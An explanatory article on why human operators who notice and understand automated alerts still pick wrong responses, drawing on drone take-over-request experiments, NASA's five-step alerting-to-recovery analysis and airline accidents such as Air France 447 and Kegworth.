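# Operator training and the limits of alerts: why people act on highlighted information and still choose the wrong response

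## The steps between an alert and the right response

Many systems, such as drones, airliners, chemical plants, partly self-driving cars and hospital monitors, now run by themselves most of the time and alert a human operator when something goes wrong. The operator may have only seconds to respond. An alert can get the operator's attention and explain what has gone wrong, but the operator must still choose what to do, and people often choose the wrong response even when they have noticed and understood the problem.

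A simulated drone with a damaged propeller is flying towards an obstacle. Its software requests help, the screen marks the propeller icon in yellow, and a synthetic voice names the problem. The operator orders the drone to land immediately, although another icon on the screen shows that landing is impossible at that spot. That icon is not highlighted, because the landing conditions were not among the causes of the request. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, found that many of the untrained participants in their online experiment made this mistake when a propeller or camera was damaged and an obstacle lay ahead. The researchers concluded that perceiving information and deciding how to deal with it "are two separate processes".

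An *alert* is a signal from an automated system that something needs the operator's attention. *The Role of Alerting System Failures in Loss of Control Accidents* (Mumaw, Haworth and Feary, 2019) counts as an alert any change in an airliner's cockpit that designers meant to attract attention, such as a sound, a voice, a light or a flashing number, but not a needle drifting into a permanently painted red zone. A *take-over request* is an alert from a self-operating machine that a person needs to take control or decide. *Highlighting* means marking some of the displayed information as relevant to the alert, for example by colour.

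US aviation rules grade cockpit alerts by urgency. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. A pilot learns from the grade how soon to act, but not which action to take.

Designers can choose whether an alert tells the operator what to do. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, a study of pilots meeting ice in flight, compares two kinds of aid. A *status display* shows what is wrong and leaves the operator to choose the action, while a *command display* shows what to do. Boeing's cockpits have examples of both. When the aircraft rolls past 35 degrees, a voice gives the status alert "bank angle". Boeing later developed a command alert for 45 degrees, in which the voice calls "roll left" (if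 left is the way back to level) and an arrow points in that direction. The drone's request was a status alert, since it named the cause but left the operator to pick one of six responses.

### Five steps from alert to recovery

In work for NASA, Mumaw and colleagues divide the path from an alert to safety into five steps, which they call the integrated alerting-to-recovery sequence. The operator has to orient to the change, understand it, identify the appropriate actions, prioritize them, and execute them. They devised the sequence for airline cockpits, but Mumaw's earlier paper, *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, describes the same steps for the operator of any safety-critical system. He adds that, in his experience, aircraft certification reviews give a lot of weight to the mere presence of an alert and rarely explore the rest of the sequence.

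Orienting means registering that something important has changed. Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was on its landing approach in February 2009 when a failed radio altimeter put the automatic throttle into the wrong mode, and the aircraft slowed below its target speed of 144 knots. At 127 knots, the box around the speed reading began to flash amber. It flashed for about ten seconds while the crew, behind on a checklist, did nothing. They did notice when the stick shaker came on at 108 knots. This device rattles the control column when the wing is close to losing its lift (a stall).

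In June of the same year, the crew of Air France flight 447 failed to understand a stall warning. Ice in the speed probes had made the airspeed readings unreliable, and the crew recognised this and took manual control. The aircraft then stalled and the warning sounded, but Mumaw and colleagues judge that the pilots did not have enough training to understand what it meant. The warning was also misleading, because it started again when the pilots later correctly pushed the nose down, and they went back to holding the nose high. The misunderstanding was plainer on West Caribbean flight 708 in 2005, when the stall warning sounded for more than two minutes and the pilot told air traffic control that both engines had failed.

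The drone operators went wrong at the third step, identifying the appropriate actions. This step is usually called *response selection*, which means choosing an action once the problem has been noticed and understood. Pilots recover from an approaching stall by lowering the nose and adding thrust. On Colgan flight 3407, in February 2009, the stick shaker warned of an approaching stall, but the pilot did not respond this way, although his training and the operating guidance called for it. On Kenya Airways flight 507, in 2007, the aircraft rolled until an automated voice called "bank angle", and the pilot kept rolling it further from level. The stick shaker did make pilots aware of the problem, but they still handled it badly. Mumaw contrasts such cases with slow loss of speed, which crews often fail to notice at all.

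Mumaw and colleagues worked from accident reports and inferred the failed step largely from what the pilots did, so their distinction between failures of understanding and failures of selection calls for some caution. A pilot who rolls the wrong way may have known the aircraft's attitude and chosen badly, or he may have been disoriented and chosen a sensible response to the attitude he thought the aircraft was in.

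None of the accidents in the NASA study involved a failure at the fourth step, putting actions in order of priority. Better evidence on this step comes from process plants. Neville Stanton's *Alarm initiated activities* (1994), a review of how control-room staff handle alarms, describes experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which people busy with one fault would not act on another, which the researchers called cognitive lockup. Recordings of eye movements showed that people looked at a fault many times before doing anything about it, so they could see a second fault and still leave it untreated. Stanton does not regard this as simple error, because someone who breaks off to deal with a new fault may lose their place in the old one, and finishing one job at a time can make success more likely even if the plant runs less well meanwhile.

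An operator can choose the right response and still fail to carry it out. After the stick shaker came on, the first officer of Turkish 1951 pushed the thrust levers forward, as he should have, but the automatic throttle was still on and pulled them back to idle. In 2012, the captain of Bhoja Air flight 213 responded to a ground-proximity warning by raising the nose, but not enough to stop the descent.

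### Why noticing and choosing are separate

Two older ideas from psychology and engineering help explain the gap between the second step and the third. One is *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. In the usual account, by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, it has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The drone operator perceives the damaged propeller, comprehends that the drone can no longer fly precisely, and projects that it may hit the obstacle. An operator can do all of this correctly without having considered any possible response.

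Full situation awareness seems to include the landing icon, since the state of the ground below is part of the situation. If so, an alert that highlights only the causes of a problem leaves out part of the awareness that the operator's decision requires, namely the facts about the responses.

The other idea is Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into three levels. Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, set it out in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Skill-based behaviour is practised action that runs smoothly without conscious control, like riding a bicycle. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or a written procedure. When no rule fits, the person has to use knowledge-based behaviour, which means stating a goal, thinking up plans, and testing them either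 mentally, against an understanding of how the system works, or by trial and error.

According to Rasmussen, people working at the rule-based level treat information as *signs*, cues that trigger or adjust a stored action. At the knowledge-based level, they treat it as *symbols*, which represent how the system works and can be used to reason about it. Signs are quick to use, but they don't help people work out a new rule or predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. Whether someone treats information as a sign or a symbol generally depends on what they intend and expect, not on the form of the display, so the same yellow alert icon can prompt one operator to reason about the system and another to act from habit.

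He illustrates this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. One operator told Congress that he had used the emergency procedure to interpret a gauge and concluded that there was too much coolant in the system, when the reactor was actually losing it. The crew had noticed a great deal, but another operator described them trying to work out which of several procedures to follow when nobody had written one for what was happening.

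"Propeller damaged, so land" looks like a rule of the same sort, and it would be a good one over open ground. But the instructions in the drone experiment told participants to land immediately only where the icon showed that landing was possible. That participants followed the simpler rule is a guess, since the experiment did not record their reasons. Gundappa and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that participants may have paid no attention to the landing icon because it was not highlighted. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, participants could know exactly what was wrong with the drone and still not consider whether the response they chose was possible.

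Chris Johnson, of the University of Glasgow, lists the typical errors at the rule-based level as misclassifying the situation, applying the wrong rule, and misremembering the right one. Misclassifying the situation means failing to understand the problem, but someone can understand the problem completely and still apply the wrong rule.

Stanton reports the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's view that Rasmussen's scheme oversimplifies human thinking at best and leads to wrong inferences at worst. Stanton himself considers it a workable approximation, as long as nobody mistakes it for a full psychological theory. He also cites James Reason, who studied human error, as arguing that most serious incidents end up requiring knowledge-based behaviour, because they may begin in a familiar way but rarely continue predictably. If Reason is right, a familiar-looking alert is particularly hazardous when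 circumstances have changed, because it will prompt operators to apply a rule that used to work.

### What an operator must know

To answer an alert well, an operator has to know what it means, which responses are possible, and what each response uses up, including time. In Stanton's example, a control-room operator gets an alarm because a pump filling a tank has overheated. The pump may be faulty, the vessel that feeds it may be empty, the supply pipe may be blocked or leaking, or someone may have left a valve closed. The operator can stop the pump, which clears the alarm, and fill the tank through another pipe. Or the operator can look for the cause and, if it is a closed valve, open the valve and keep checking the pump. Stanton thinks these two courses might be equally successful, so there can be more than one right response. But looking for the cause takes time, and the pump may be getting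 hotter.

A *response option* is an action open to the operator after an alert, together with the conditions under which it works. For example, "land immediately" is an option only where the ground allows it. The *resource margin* is the battery, fuel, height or time left after subtracting what the option needs and the reserve. A landing site with a negative margin is not an option, even if it looks close on the map. In some of the drone scenarios, people did not know how much battery they would need to reach a landing spot, and nothing in the alert would have helped them work it out.

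The correct response can also fail because too little height or time remains. On Asiana flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, the low-speed alert got the pilot's attention when the aircraft was roughly 120 feet above the runway. The correct response was to add thrust and climb away, but engines need time to build up thrust, and from that height the aircraft could no longer recover.

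### A simple model

It helps to write the steps as a chain of probabilities:

P(right response) = P(notice) × P(understand, given noticed) × P(select, given understood) × P(execute, given selected)

Each factor is calculated only from the people who completed the previous step. The selection factor includes prioritising, since putting the wrong action first is one way of choosing wrongly. The figures in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

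| Case | Notice | Understand | Select | Execute | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | about 36% |
| Perfect noticing | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | about 41% |
| Better selection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | about 66% |

Making the alert so loud or bright that nobody could miss it would improve the result by about four percentage points, compared with about 29 for bringing selection up to the level of the other steps. As long as selection stays at 0.5, the result cannot exceed 50%, however much the other steps improve.

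The model is cruder than it looks. It leaves out lucky guesses, which matter when an operator has only six buttons to choose from. A new alert may well change several factors at once, though the model makes it easy to assume that each can be changed separately. Gundappa and colleagues note that performance in the damaged-propeller scenarios could be lower with highlighting than without it, because people recognized the problem but responded wrongly. Such an alert raises the first factor and may lower the third.

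People who ignore alerts after many false alarms have stopped believing them. In the flight-simulator experiment in *Safety vs. Security* (2019), 11 pilots who had received false ground-proximity warnings on one approach switched the system off on the next. The drone operators had a different problem, because they believed their alert but chose the wrong response to it.

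## An experiment with highlighted alerts and untrained drone operators

Gundappa and colleagues wanted to know how a self-flying drone should word and display a request for help, and in particular whether a spoken explanation adds anything to highlighted icons. They came across the mistaken landings while looking into why accuracy varied so much between scenarios.

The researchers recruited 400 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were native English speakers, and they did not need experience of flying drones. The researchers built 20 scenarios and five alert designs, and each participant saw ten scenarios with one design. Each design had 80 participants, and each scenario within a design had 40. Each participant received £1.75 for a session of about 14 minutes.

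In each scenario, a simulated drone flew by itself for 20 to 30 seconds and then got into difficulty. A beep marked the start of a ten-second alert, during which the participant could study the drone's camera view and a set of icons. The icons showed, among other things, whether the propeller and camera were working and whether the drone could land where it was. The video then stopped, six buttons appeared, and a counter ran down from seven seconds. Four buttons moved the drone up, down, left or right. The other two were landing options, such as "land immediately" and "land under shelter", which changed between scenarios. At least one button was right and at least one was wrong.

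The five designs differed only in what happened during the ten seconds:

- Beeps only. One beep opened the alert and another closed it. The icons were on the screen, but nothing marked the relevant ones.
- Highlighting. After the opening beep, the display marked the icons related to the problem.
- Highlighting and speech. A voice also gave the reason for the request in full sentences.
- Highlighting and clipped speech. The voice used sentence fragments.
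- Highlighting in step with speech. The display marked each icon only when the voice reached it.

To make the scenarios realistic, the researchers asked ten drone users what tends to go wrong and combined these problems in pairs, such as a technical fault with an obstacle. Six scenarios included a low battery, five a damaged propeller and three a damaged camera. After a pilot study with beeps only, the researchers made the easiest scenarios harder, because alerts can't improve answers that are already nearly all correct. Accuracy in the experiment therefore depends partly on the difficulty they chose, and is a poor guide to how often a working drone operator would make mistakes. Gundappa and colleagues interpret only whether the differences between designs are significant, not how large they are.

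### The briefing

Before the first video, the researchers gave participants a *briefing*, which explained the rules but included no practice. It covered the icons, the kinds of trouble to expect and some facts about drones. The drone was not waterproof, so rain and snow would damage it inside. Fog is thicker near the ground and wind is stronger high up, so changing altitude could help with either. Obstacles and low flying could cause physical damage. A drone with a damaged propeller or camera would fly less precisely, so obstacles would be more dangerous than usual and landing might require more open space.

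The briefing included the rule about landing immediately only where the icon allowed it. It also explained that one button would always name a particular landing place, even when no suitable place existed.

The researchers expected participants to combine these facts to find the right answer, which is hard for someone who has only just read them. Participants then watched one demonstration video that showed and explained the correct solution, but they did not choose a response to it themselves. Anyone who later landed the drone where it could not land broke a rule they had read a few minutes earlier.

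### Accuracy with each alert

Across all 20 scenarios, participants who had only beeps chose a correct response 48.74% of the time. Highlighting raised this to 51.32%, and highlighting with speech raised it to 57.32%. Out of roughly 800 answers, highlighting with speech produced about 71 more correct ones than beeps alone, while highlighting without speech produced only about 22 more.

Few of the errors came from running out of time. Under these three designs, participants gave no answer in 113 trials, fewer than 5% of the total, and they blamed a lack of time in 75 of them. In another 28, they said that none of the solutions fitted, although at least one always did. Participants took about three seconds on average to answer, whatever the design, so Gundappa and colleagues suggest that the seven-second limit could be cut to five. That seems a weak argument when about half the answers were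 wrong, because some participants might have chosen better if they had used the other four seconds.

The averages hid differences between three types of scenario. Drawing attention to the problem improved accuracy in 13 of the 20 scenarios. The mistaken landings occurred in five scenarios where the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle ahead. In the remaining two, participants misunderstood the landing options or did not know how much battery they would need to reach a landing site.

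Gundappa and colleagues then dropped these last seven scenarios and ran their significance tests on the other 13. Accuracy on those was 48.74% with beeps only, 56.86% with highlighting, and 67.63% with highlighting and speech. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between scenarios, they found highlighting with speech significantly better than beeps (z = 2.95, p < 0.01) and highlighting alone (z = 2.71, p < 0.01). They report no test of highlighting alone against beeps, and no test on the full set of 20 scenarios. Clipped speech and highlighting synchronized with speech were both slightly worse than the ordinary spoken version, but not significantly.

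After each choice, participants also rated how well they had recognised the situation and how obvious the solution had been. Those who got highlighting and speech were more confident that they had recognised the situation than those who heard only beeps (p < 0.001). They also found the solution a little more obvious, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.11). These ratings come from the 13 scenarios that the researchers kept, where noticing the problem tended to lead to the right answer. Even in these scenarios, a better alert did not clearly make the answer more obvious. There may still be a small effect, and people may be poor judges of how obvious a solution is, particularly when they have just picked the wrong one.

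The participants' comments fit this. When asked for feedback at the end, a number of them said that choosing the correct solution had been difficult and that they would have liked the message to give a hint.

### The seven dropped scenarios

Gundappa and colleagues do not give the accuracy for the seven scenarios that they dropped, but it is possible to work it out from the averages. If every scenario counts equally, accuracy with highlighting in the dropped scenarios was

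(20 × 51.32 − 13 × 56.86) / 7 ≈ 41%

The same calculation gives about 38% with highlighting and speech, and 48.7% with beeps only. The table's last column lists these calculated figures, which do not appear in the paper.

| Alert | All 20 scenarios | The 13 kept | The 7 dropped (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.74% | 48.74% | about 48.7% |
| Highlighting | 51.32% | 56.86% | about 41% |
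| Highlighting and speech | 57.32% | 67.63% | about 38% |

On these figures, the alerts helped people in the 13 scenarios but made them do worse in the other seven, by about eight percentage points with highlighting alone and eleven with speech added.

The assumption of equal weights is nearly exact, because 40 people saw each scenario under each design and technical problems spoiled only ten of the 2,400 trials. The baseline is less certain, because the paper gives the same 48.74% for beeps only in all 20 scenarios and in the 13, and one of the two may be a copying error. The figure for all 20 looks right. Technical problems left 794 trials, and 387 right answers out of 794 is 48.74%. The other two averages for the full set also match whole numbers of right answers (409 out of 797 and 458 out of 799), which would be unlikely if they contained errors. The match could be a coincidence, since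 252 right answers out of 517 would also give 48.74% for the 13 scenarios, but if one figure is wrong, it is probably that one.

An error of a few points there would matter. If the true baseline for the 13 scenarios were 53%, the baseline for the other seven would be about 41%, and highlighting would have done no harm in them. The samples are also small. Each design had about 280 trials in the dropped scenarios, so beeps and highlighting differ by about 20 answers, which could well be chance. The gap for speech is harder to attribute to chance, but each person gave several of the answers, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent answers would provide.

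The calculation also combines the five scenarios where landing was impossible with the two where the landing options were unclear, so it can't show how much each type contributed. For the first five, Gundappa and colleagues say only that performance could be lower with highlighting or speech, and they give no figures.

The researchers defend the exclusion by arguing that the alert drew attention to the problem in these scenarios too, although the accuracy score did not reflect this. They recommend that similar studies separate the two effects. Their position is reasonable for studying how best to communicate a fault, but someone responsible for the drone will care more about whether it crashes and is better guided by the averages over all 20 scenarios. Across those scenarios, the gain from highlighting and speech over beeps was 8.6 percentage points, less than half of the 18.9 points in the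 scenarios that the researchers kept.

Another problem is that the researchers decided what to exclude after seeing the results. Their rule for the five scenarios depends on features of the scenario (damage, an obstacle and no possible landing) and applies equally to all the alert designs, so it is less arbitrary than deleting whatever went badly. But they chose the rule by looking at where people had gone wrong, and significance tests run after such a choice make the evidence look stronger than it is. To their credit, they describe the exclusion openly and print both sets of averages, which lets readers work out what happened in the dropped scenarios.

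The case for dropping the other two scenarios is mixed. In one, the wording of a button was unclear, so a wrong answer may be due to the wording rather than the participant. In the other, participants didn't know how much battery it would take to reach a landing place, which is a weaker reason to drop the scenario because real operators face the same problem.

### Why a better alert might lead to a worse choice

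One speculative explanation for how people could do worse with more information is that some participants who heard only beeps overlooked the damaged propeller, saw the obstacle in the camera view and steered away from it. If steering away was a correct response, they got the right answer because they had missed part of the problem. Participants whose attention went to the propeller would have had a reason to land the drone.

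The layout of the task may also have contributed. Participants saw the icons during the video, but the buttons appeared only after it had cut off. Participants who had not checked the landing icon by then probably could not go back to it. They all also learned which landing place was on offer only when they could no longer see the ground. Gundappa and colleagues consider the sudden cut-off a drawback and suggest putting the buttons on a separate screen in a laboratory version. Some of the impossible landings may therefore have happened because participants did not look at an icon or forgot it, and a display that stayed visible might have prevented these errors without any training.

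In other respects the task was easier than real work. A drone got into trouble within half a minute, ten times in a row, so nobody had to stay alert through hours of uneventful flight. Participants pressed buttons instead of flying the drones. The researchers chose buttons so that novices could take part and their handling skills wouldn't affect the results, but the buttons also gave participants a ready-made list of responses, whereas an operator with a real remote control has to think of the responses first.

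The experiment had no trained group, which is its most important limitation for anyone preparing operators. Gundappa and colleagues write that the mistaken landings point to the importance of training, but this is an inference from the errors of untrained people. They recommend a laboratory study with a longer training phase, which the COVID-19 pandemic had prevented them from running. Reading the landing rule once was not enough for many participants. Practice might have prevented their mistakes, but so might highlighting the landing icon as well as the damaged propeller, which the researchers also suggest studying.

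### Later work with the drone scenarios

Researchers connected with the same project have since reused the scenarios to vary the number of responses people could choose from, rather than the type of alert. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) gave a new group of participants ten scenarios in which only one response worked, and included 274 of them in the analysis. Everyone saw highlighted icons, with a key on the screen throughout the video. Participants also made a choice in a trial run beforehand, and after each scenario they learned whether they had saved the drone or why it had crashed. One group could press all six buttons. For the others, a simulated AI system greyed out all but four, two or one, always leaving the correct response available. The accuracy figures cover only the first nine scenarios, because the researchers made every response fail in the tenth.

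Participants with only the correct button left were much more accurate than the rest. Averaged over the nine scenarios, however, cutting the choice from six buttons to four or two made no significant difference to accuracy. This may be because Faas and colleagues kept the wrong buttons that participants in the original experiment had pressed most often, so the system removed mainly responses that few people wanted and left the most tempting mistake in place. Their regression estimates imply that participants with two buttons were right about half the time in the first scenario, no better than if they had guessed.

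The same estimates suggest that people improved. With all six buttons, accuracy rose from about a third in the first scenario to about 60% by the ninth, which closed an initial gap of about 15 percentage points with the two-button group. Participants may have learned from the feedback, but everyone received it, so there is no group without feedback to compare them with. Differences in difficulty between the scenarios may also explain some of the change.

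*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports more results from the same 274 people, who explained each choice in writing before learning the outcome. The researchers concluded from these explanations that participants understood the criteria for a decision, although the accuracy scores showed that they found the task hard. One participant wrote, "The camera broke, I couldn't continue the flight path". This person clearly understood the fault, but gave only a reason for not flying on, without mentioning whether the drone could land. Because participants wrote their explanations after choosing, some may have been justifying a guess.

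Neither paper involves experienced pilots. For *Seeing, Hearing, Feeling*, however, Knieriemen, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) asked 55 of them to describe realistic situations in which a self-flying drone would get into trouble. Of the 154 situations the pilots described, 56 involved a collision, 19 a hardware fault such as a damaged propeller, and 17 a battery problem. The kinds of problems in the dropped scenarios are therefore realistic, although the original experiment used technical faults more often than the pilots mentioned them.

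Eight pilots then designed alerts on a paper mock-up of a control room, using drawings, sounds and vibrations. For a drone whose battery might not last until it reached the ground station, one participant typed a message to be spoken aloud that included the words "Power drop leads to insufficient capacity to reach the destination". This is more useful than "battery low" because it rules out flying on to the destination, but the operator still has to find somewhere else to land. Knieriemen and colleagues recorded which alerts the pilots preferred but did not test whether those alerts led to better choices. They plan to study reaction time, situation awareness and mental workload in a drone simulator.

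Their paper cites the original experiment's gain in accuracy without mentioning that the researchers excluded seven scenarios. It also describes the gain as partly an improvement over spoken messages alone, a condition the experiment did not include. Someone who read only this account of the experiment would have no reason to suspect that an alert could lower accuracy.

According to Perspicuous Computing's project page *E2*, the group plans to build a physical control centre for overseeing several drones. It also plans to develop explanations that cover the past and the foreseeable future as well as the drone's current state. If a drone's battery is failing, for example, an explanation could include whether the drone will reach a particular landing place. The project's stated goals do not include comparing trained and untrained operators.

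## Finding the step at which responses fail

People working to improve responses to alerts usually start with a file of incidents, and the remedy for each incident depends on which step failed. Airline accidents are useful for learning how to find that step because flight recorders usually preserve which alerts sounded, how long they lasted, and what the pilots did with the controls.

In 2010 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group from the US government and the aviation industry, began reviewing 18 accidents and serious incidents in which pilots had lost track of their aircraft's speed or attitude (its angle to the horizon). The team listed "ineffective alerting" as a factor in every one. That label covers both an aircraft with no alarm and a pilot who hears the alarm and pulls the wrong way, so it is little help in deciding what to fix. Mumaw and colleagues examined a wider set of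 28 such events, from 1998 to 2014, and used the five steps of the alerting-to-recovery sequence to find where each response failed.

### How to classify an event

One flight can run into several hazards (unsafe conditions such as low airspeed or a steep bank), so Mumaw and colleagues classified each hazard separately. From the accident report, they noted which alerts occurred and in what order, what the pilot should have done, and what the pilot did. They left out hazards that arose after the aircraft was out of control. For each hazard, they checked the steps in order and stopped at the first one that failed.

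| Result | When it applies |
|---|---|
| No alert | The aircraft had no alert for the hazard, the alert malfunctioned, or it came too late for recovery |
| Alert not detected | The alert lasted more than five seconds, but the pilot did nothing appropriate and the crew did not discuss the hazard |
| Alert not understood | The pilot knew there was an alert but not what it meant |
| Wrong action | The pilot understood the alert but did something other than the appropriate action |
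| Wrong priority | The pilot knew the right action but dealt with something less important |
| Poor execution | The pilot tried the right action too weakly, too slowly or incompletely, or the automation worked against it |

The top two rows are both failures to orient. Mumaw and colleagues also had a category for crews who knew the right action and decided not to take it, but none of the 28 events belonged there.

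The researchers labeled each event by the earliest step, in the order of the steps rather than in time, at which the response to any of its hazards failed. This single label can mislead. On Kenya Airways 507, the autopilot had probably failed to engage and the crew got no alert about it, so the event is labeled "no alert", even though the pilot then responded wrongly to a bank alert. Anyone using the results to plan training should therefore keep the separate classification for each hazard.

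### What counts as noticing

Analysts have to infer from what the crew did and said whether a pilot noticed an alert. On Bhoja Air 213, a windshear alert warned of a sudden change in the wind, and the first officer called for the captain to abandon the landing, but the captain did nothing. Since the crew had evidently noticed the alert, Mumaw and colleagues classified his inaction as a wrong action.

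The inference is much weaker when nobody speaks. In five of the events, the crew broke off a landing and began to climb, and then the pilot pushed the nose down towards the ground. A loud ground-proximity warning sounded for 7 to 16 seconds without changing what the pilot did. The researchers suspect the somatogravic illusion, in which strong acceleration feels like the nose rising when a pilot can't see the horizon. They classified all five warnings as undetected because they judged that the pilot's attention had narrowed too far for the sound to register. But a pilot who heard "pull up" and trusted his sense of balance instead would have behaved the same way. Mumaw and colleagues acknowledge that their judgments on ground-proximity warnings were more subjective than the others.

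A colleague can also take the place of an alert. Neither Flash Airlines 604 nor Korean Air 8509 had an alert for a steep bank, but on both flights another crew member told the captain about it. Mumaw and colleagues classified the Flash case as a wrong action and the Korean case as "no alert". This may be because the Flash captain realised he was rolling away from level, while the Korean captain was looking at a broken instrument and probably did not know how far he had rolled. Two analysts could still easily disagree about these cases, so it would be sensible for two people to classify each incident separately and write down their reasons wherever they differ.

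### Why a wrong action does not prove blame

Mumaw and colleagues describe each failure by what the pilot did, but they state that they are not suggesting the pilot caused it. Their "wrong action" category includes cases in which nobody had trained the pilot in the right action, the written procedure was vague, or nothing on the display connected the alert to a checklist.

In two of the 16 wrong actions, on AirAsia 8501 and Swiftair 5017, the pilots had received no training in the right response to a stall, because their training was based on the assumption that the aircraft's protections would prevent one. In the other 14, the pilot departed from training or operational guidance. This category doesn't separate actions that a pilot had practised from those that were only in a manual, so it doesn't show that these 14 pilots had good training and ignored it. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers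 blame a failure in training for wrong responses to stall warnings. That is consistent with the 14 cases if pilots had been told the right action, much as the drone participants had read the landing rule, but hadn't learned to do it under pressure.

The standard for a "correct" response can be doubtful. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a report from the US transport department's Volpe Center, describes Roelen and Wever's earlier study of 476 accidents. When an airline's manual contradicted the manufacturer's, Roelen and Wever treated the manufacturer's as correct, so a pilot who followed the airline's manual could be counted as having responded inappropriately.

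### What the 28 events showed

Mumaw and colleagues found 52 failed responses to hazards.

| Hazard | No alert | Not detected | Not understood | Wrong action | Poor execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to stall, or stall | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| Low airspeed | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Ground proximity | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Steep bank | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Unreliable airspeed reading | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
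| Other | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| All hazards | 17 | 10 | 4 | 16 | 5 | 52 |

In 27 of the 52 cases, the pilot had no alert in time or did not detect it. In the other 25, the pilot noticed the hazard, and taking the wrong action was by far the most common reason the response failed, accounting for 16 cases.

Counting by event supports the case for better alerts. In 20 of the 28 events, the earliest failure was a missing alert (13) or an undetected one (7), and practice in choosing a response can't help someone who doesn't know that a response is needed. In the other eight, it was a misunderstood alert (2) or a wrong action (6). Even if the pilots in all five doubtful ground-proximity cases had heard the warning, 15 of the 28 events would still have involved a missing or undetected alert.

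The count by event also leaves out many of the wrong actions. According to the case descriptions, eight of the 20 events with a missing or undetected alert also included a wrong action, usually in response to a later alert. Altogether, 15 of the 28 events included at least one wrong action. If an airline had fixed only its alerts, those pilots would still have made the same choice whenever an alert reached them.

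Mumaw's 2017 paper, an earlier stage of the same work, reports a similar pattern for a broader range of accidents. Mumaw had analysed 46 events by then and found alerting failures in all but four. Of 54 failed responses, 17 had no alert, 11 involved an undetected alert and 16 involved a wrong action. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the two studies share many accidents and much of their method.

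### Low airspeed and stall

Nine of the 15 failed responses to a stall or an approaching stall failed because the crew took the wrong action. No response to low airspeed failed that way, but the crew had to choose a response in only one of the 12 cases. In the other 11, the aircraft gave no timely alert or the crew did not detect it. The crew of Armavia 967 noticed and chose correctly, but one case is little evidence of how well pilots choose a response to low airspeed.

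The stick shaker, by contrast, is very hard to miss, so nearly every crew approaching a stall got as far as choosing a response, but many chose the wrong one. On a Provincial Airlines flight in 2005, the pilot added no thrust and held the control column back for 22 seconds, and the aircraft fell 4,200 feet before the crew recovered. On Empire Airlines 8284, the captain reduced power when the procedure called for more.

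The two hazards are often stages of one event. In 11 of the flights that came close to a stall, the aircraft had already lost speed without an alert or without the crew detecting it. This also happened in six of the nine stalls in which the pilot took the wrong action. An effective low-speed alert might have spared those pilots the harder decision. A pilot who notices the loss of speed early can often correct it by adding thrust, but a pilot near a stall has to lower the nose, sometimes close to the ground. Better alerting can therefore reduce wrong choices by giving the operator an easier choice sooner. For a drone, an alert while several landing sites are still within range should help in the same way.

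In 14 of the 15 events with a wrong action or poor execution and only one pilot at the controls, that pilot was the captain. Captains and first officers normally take turns flying, so we would expect the captain to be flying in about half of these events by chance. Mumaw and colleagues call the pattern remarkable but do not explain it. Captains may keep difficult flights for themselves, or first officers may be slower to correct a captain than a captain is to correct them. Either way, a pilot's rank is poor evidence that they can choose the right response.

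### Air France 447

The crew of Air France 447 faced two hazards, and their responses failed at different steps. The first hazard was the loss of reliable airspeed readings. The autopilot and automatic throttle switched off, and a series of messages appeared, including one to cross-check the airspeed. The crew noticed and understood the problem but did not use the checklist for it. The pilot levelled the wings and raised the nose to 11 degrees. After comments from his colleague, he pushed the nose down a few times, but not enough to stop the climb. Mumaw and colleagues classify this as a wrong action.

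The aircraft then stalled. The pilot set high thrust and kept raising the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet before it fell. All 228 people on board died. The researchers judged that the response to this hazard failed at the understanding step.

| Hazard | Noticed? | Understood? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable airspeed | Yes | Yes | Wrong action: the crew did not use the checklist |
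| Stall | Yes | No | The pilot kept the nose up |

The two failures need different remedies. For the airspeed readings, crews need a quick way to get from the message to the checklist, and practice in doing so. For the stall, they need to know what the warning means, and the warning must not start again when a pilot begins to respond correctly. The event has the single label "not understood" because understanding comes before action in the sequence, but this label leaves out the wrong action, which happened first and helped cause the stall.

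The classification of the stall is debatable. The pilot on Colgan 3407 also responded to a stall warning without lowering the nose, and Mumaw and colleagues called that a wrong action.

### Shutting down the wrong engine

A twin-engine aircraft can normally fly on one engine. If an engine fails, the crew usually shuts it down, so they must identify it correctly. Chandra and colleagues summarise a 1998 industry study of accidents in which crews responded inappropriately to engine trouble. Engines had become much more reliable over the previous 20 years, but the number of these accidents per departure had barely changed. This suggests that crews had become more likely to respond badly when an engine did fail. One possible reason is that fewer pilots had begun their careers as flight engineers, whose job included monitoring the engines.

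The best-known case is the Kegworth accident of 8 January 1989. A fan blade broke in the left engine of British Midland flight 92, a Boeing 737-400 flying from London to Belfast, and the pilots felt heavy vibration and smelled smoke. They throttled back the right engine. The left engine happened to settle down at about the same time, which seemed to confirm their choice, and they shut the right engine down. The damaged engine kept running at low power but failed when they needed more thrust for landing. The aircraft crashed beside a motorway near the English village of Kegworth, killing 47 of the 126 people on board.

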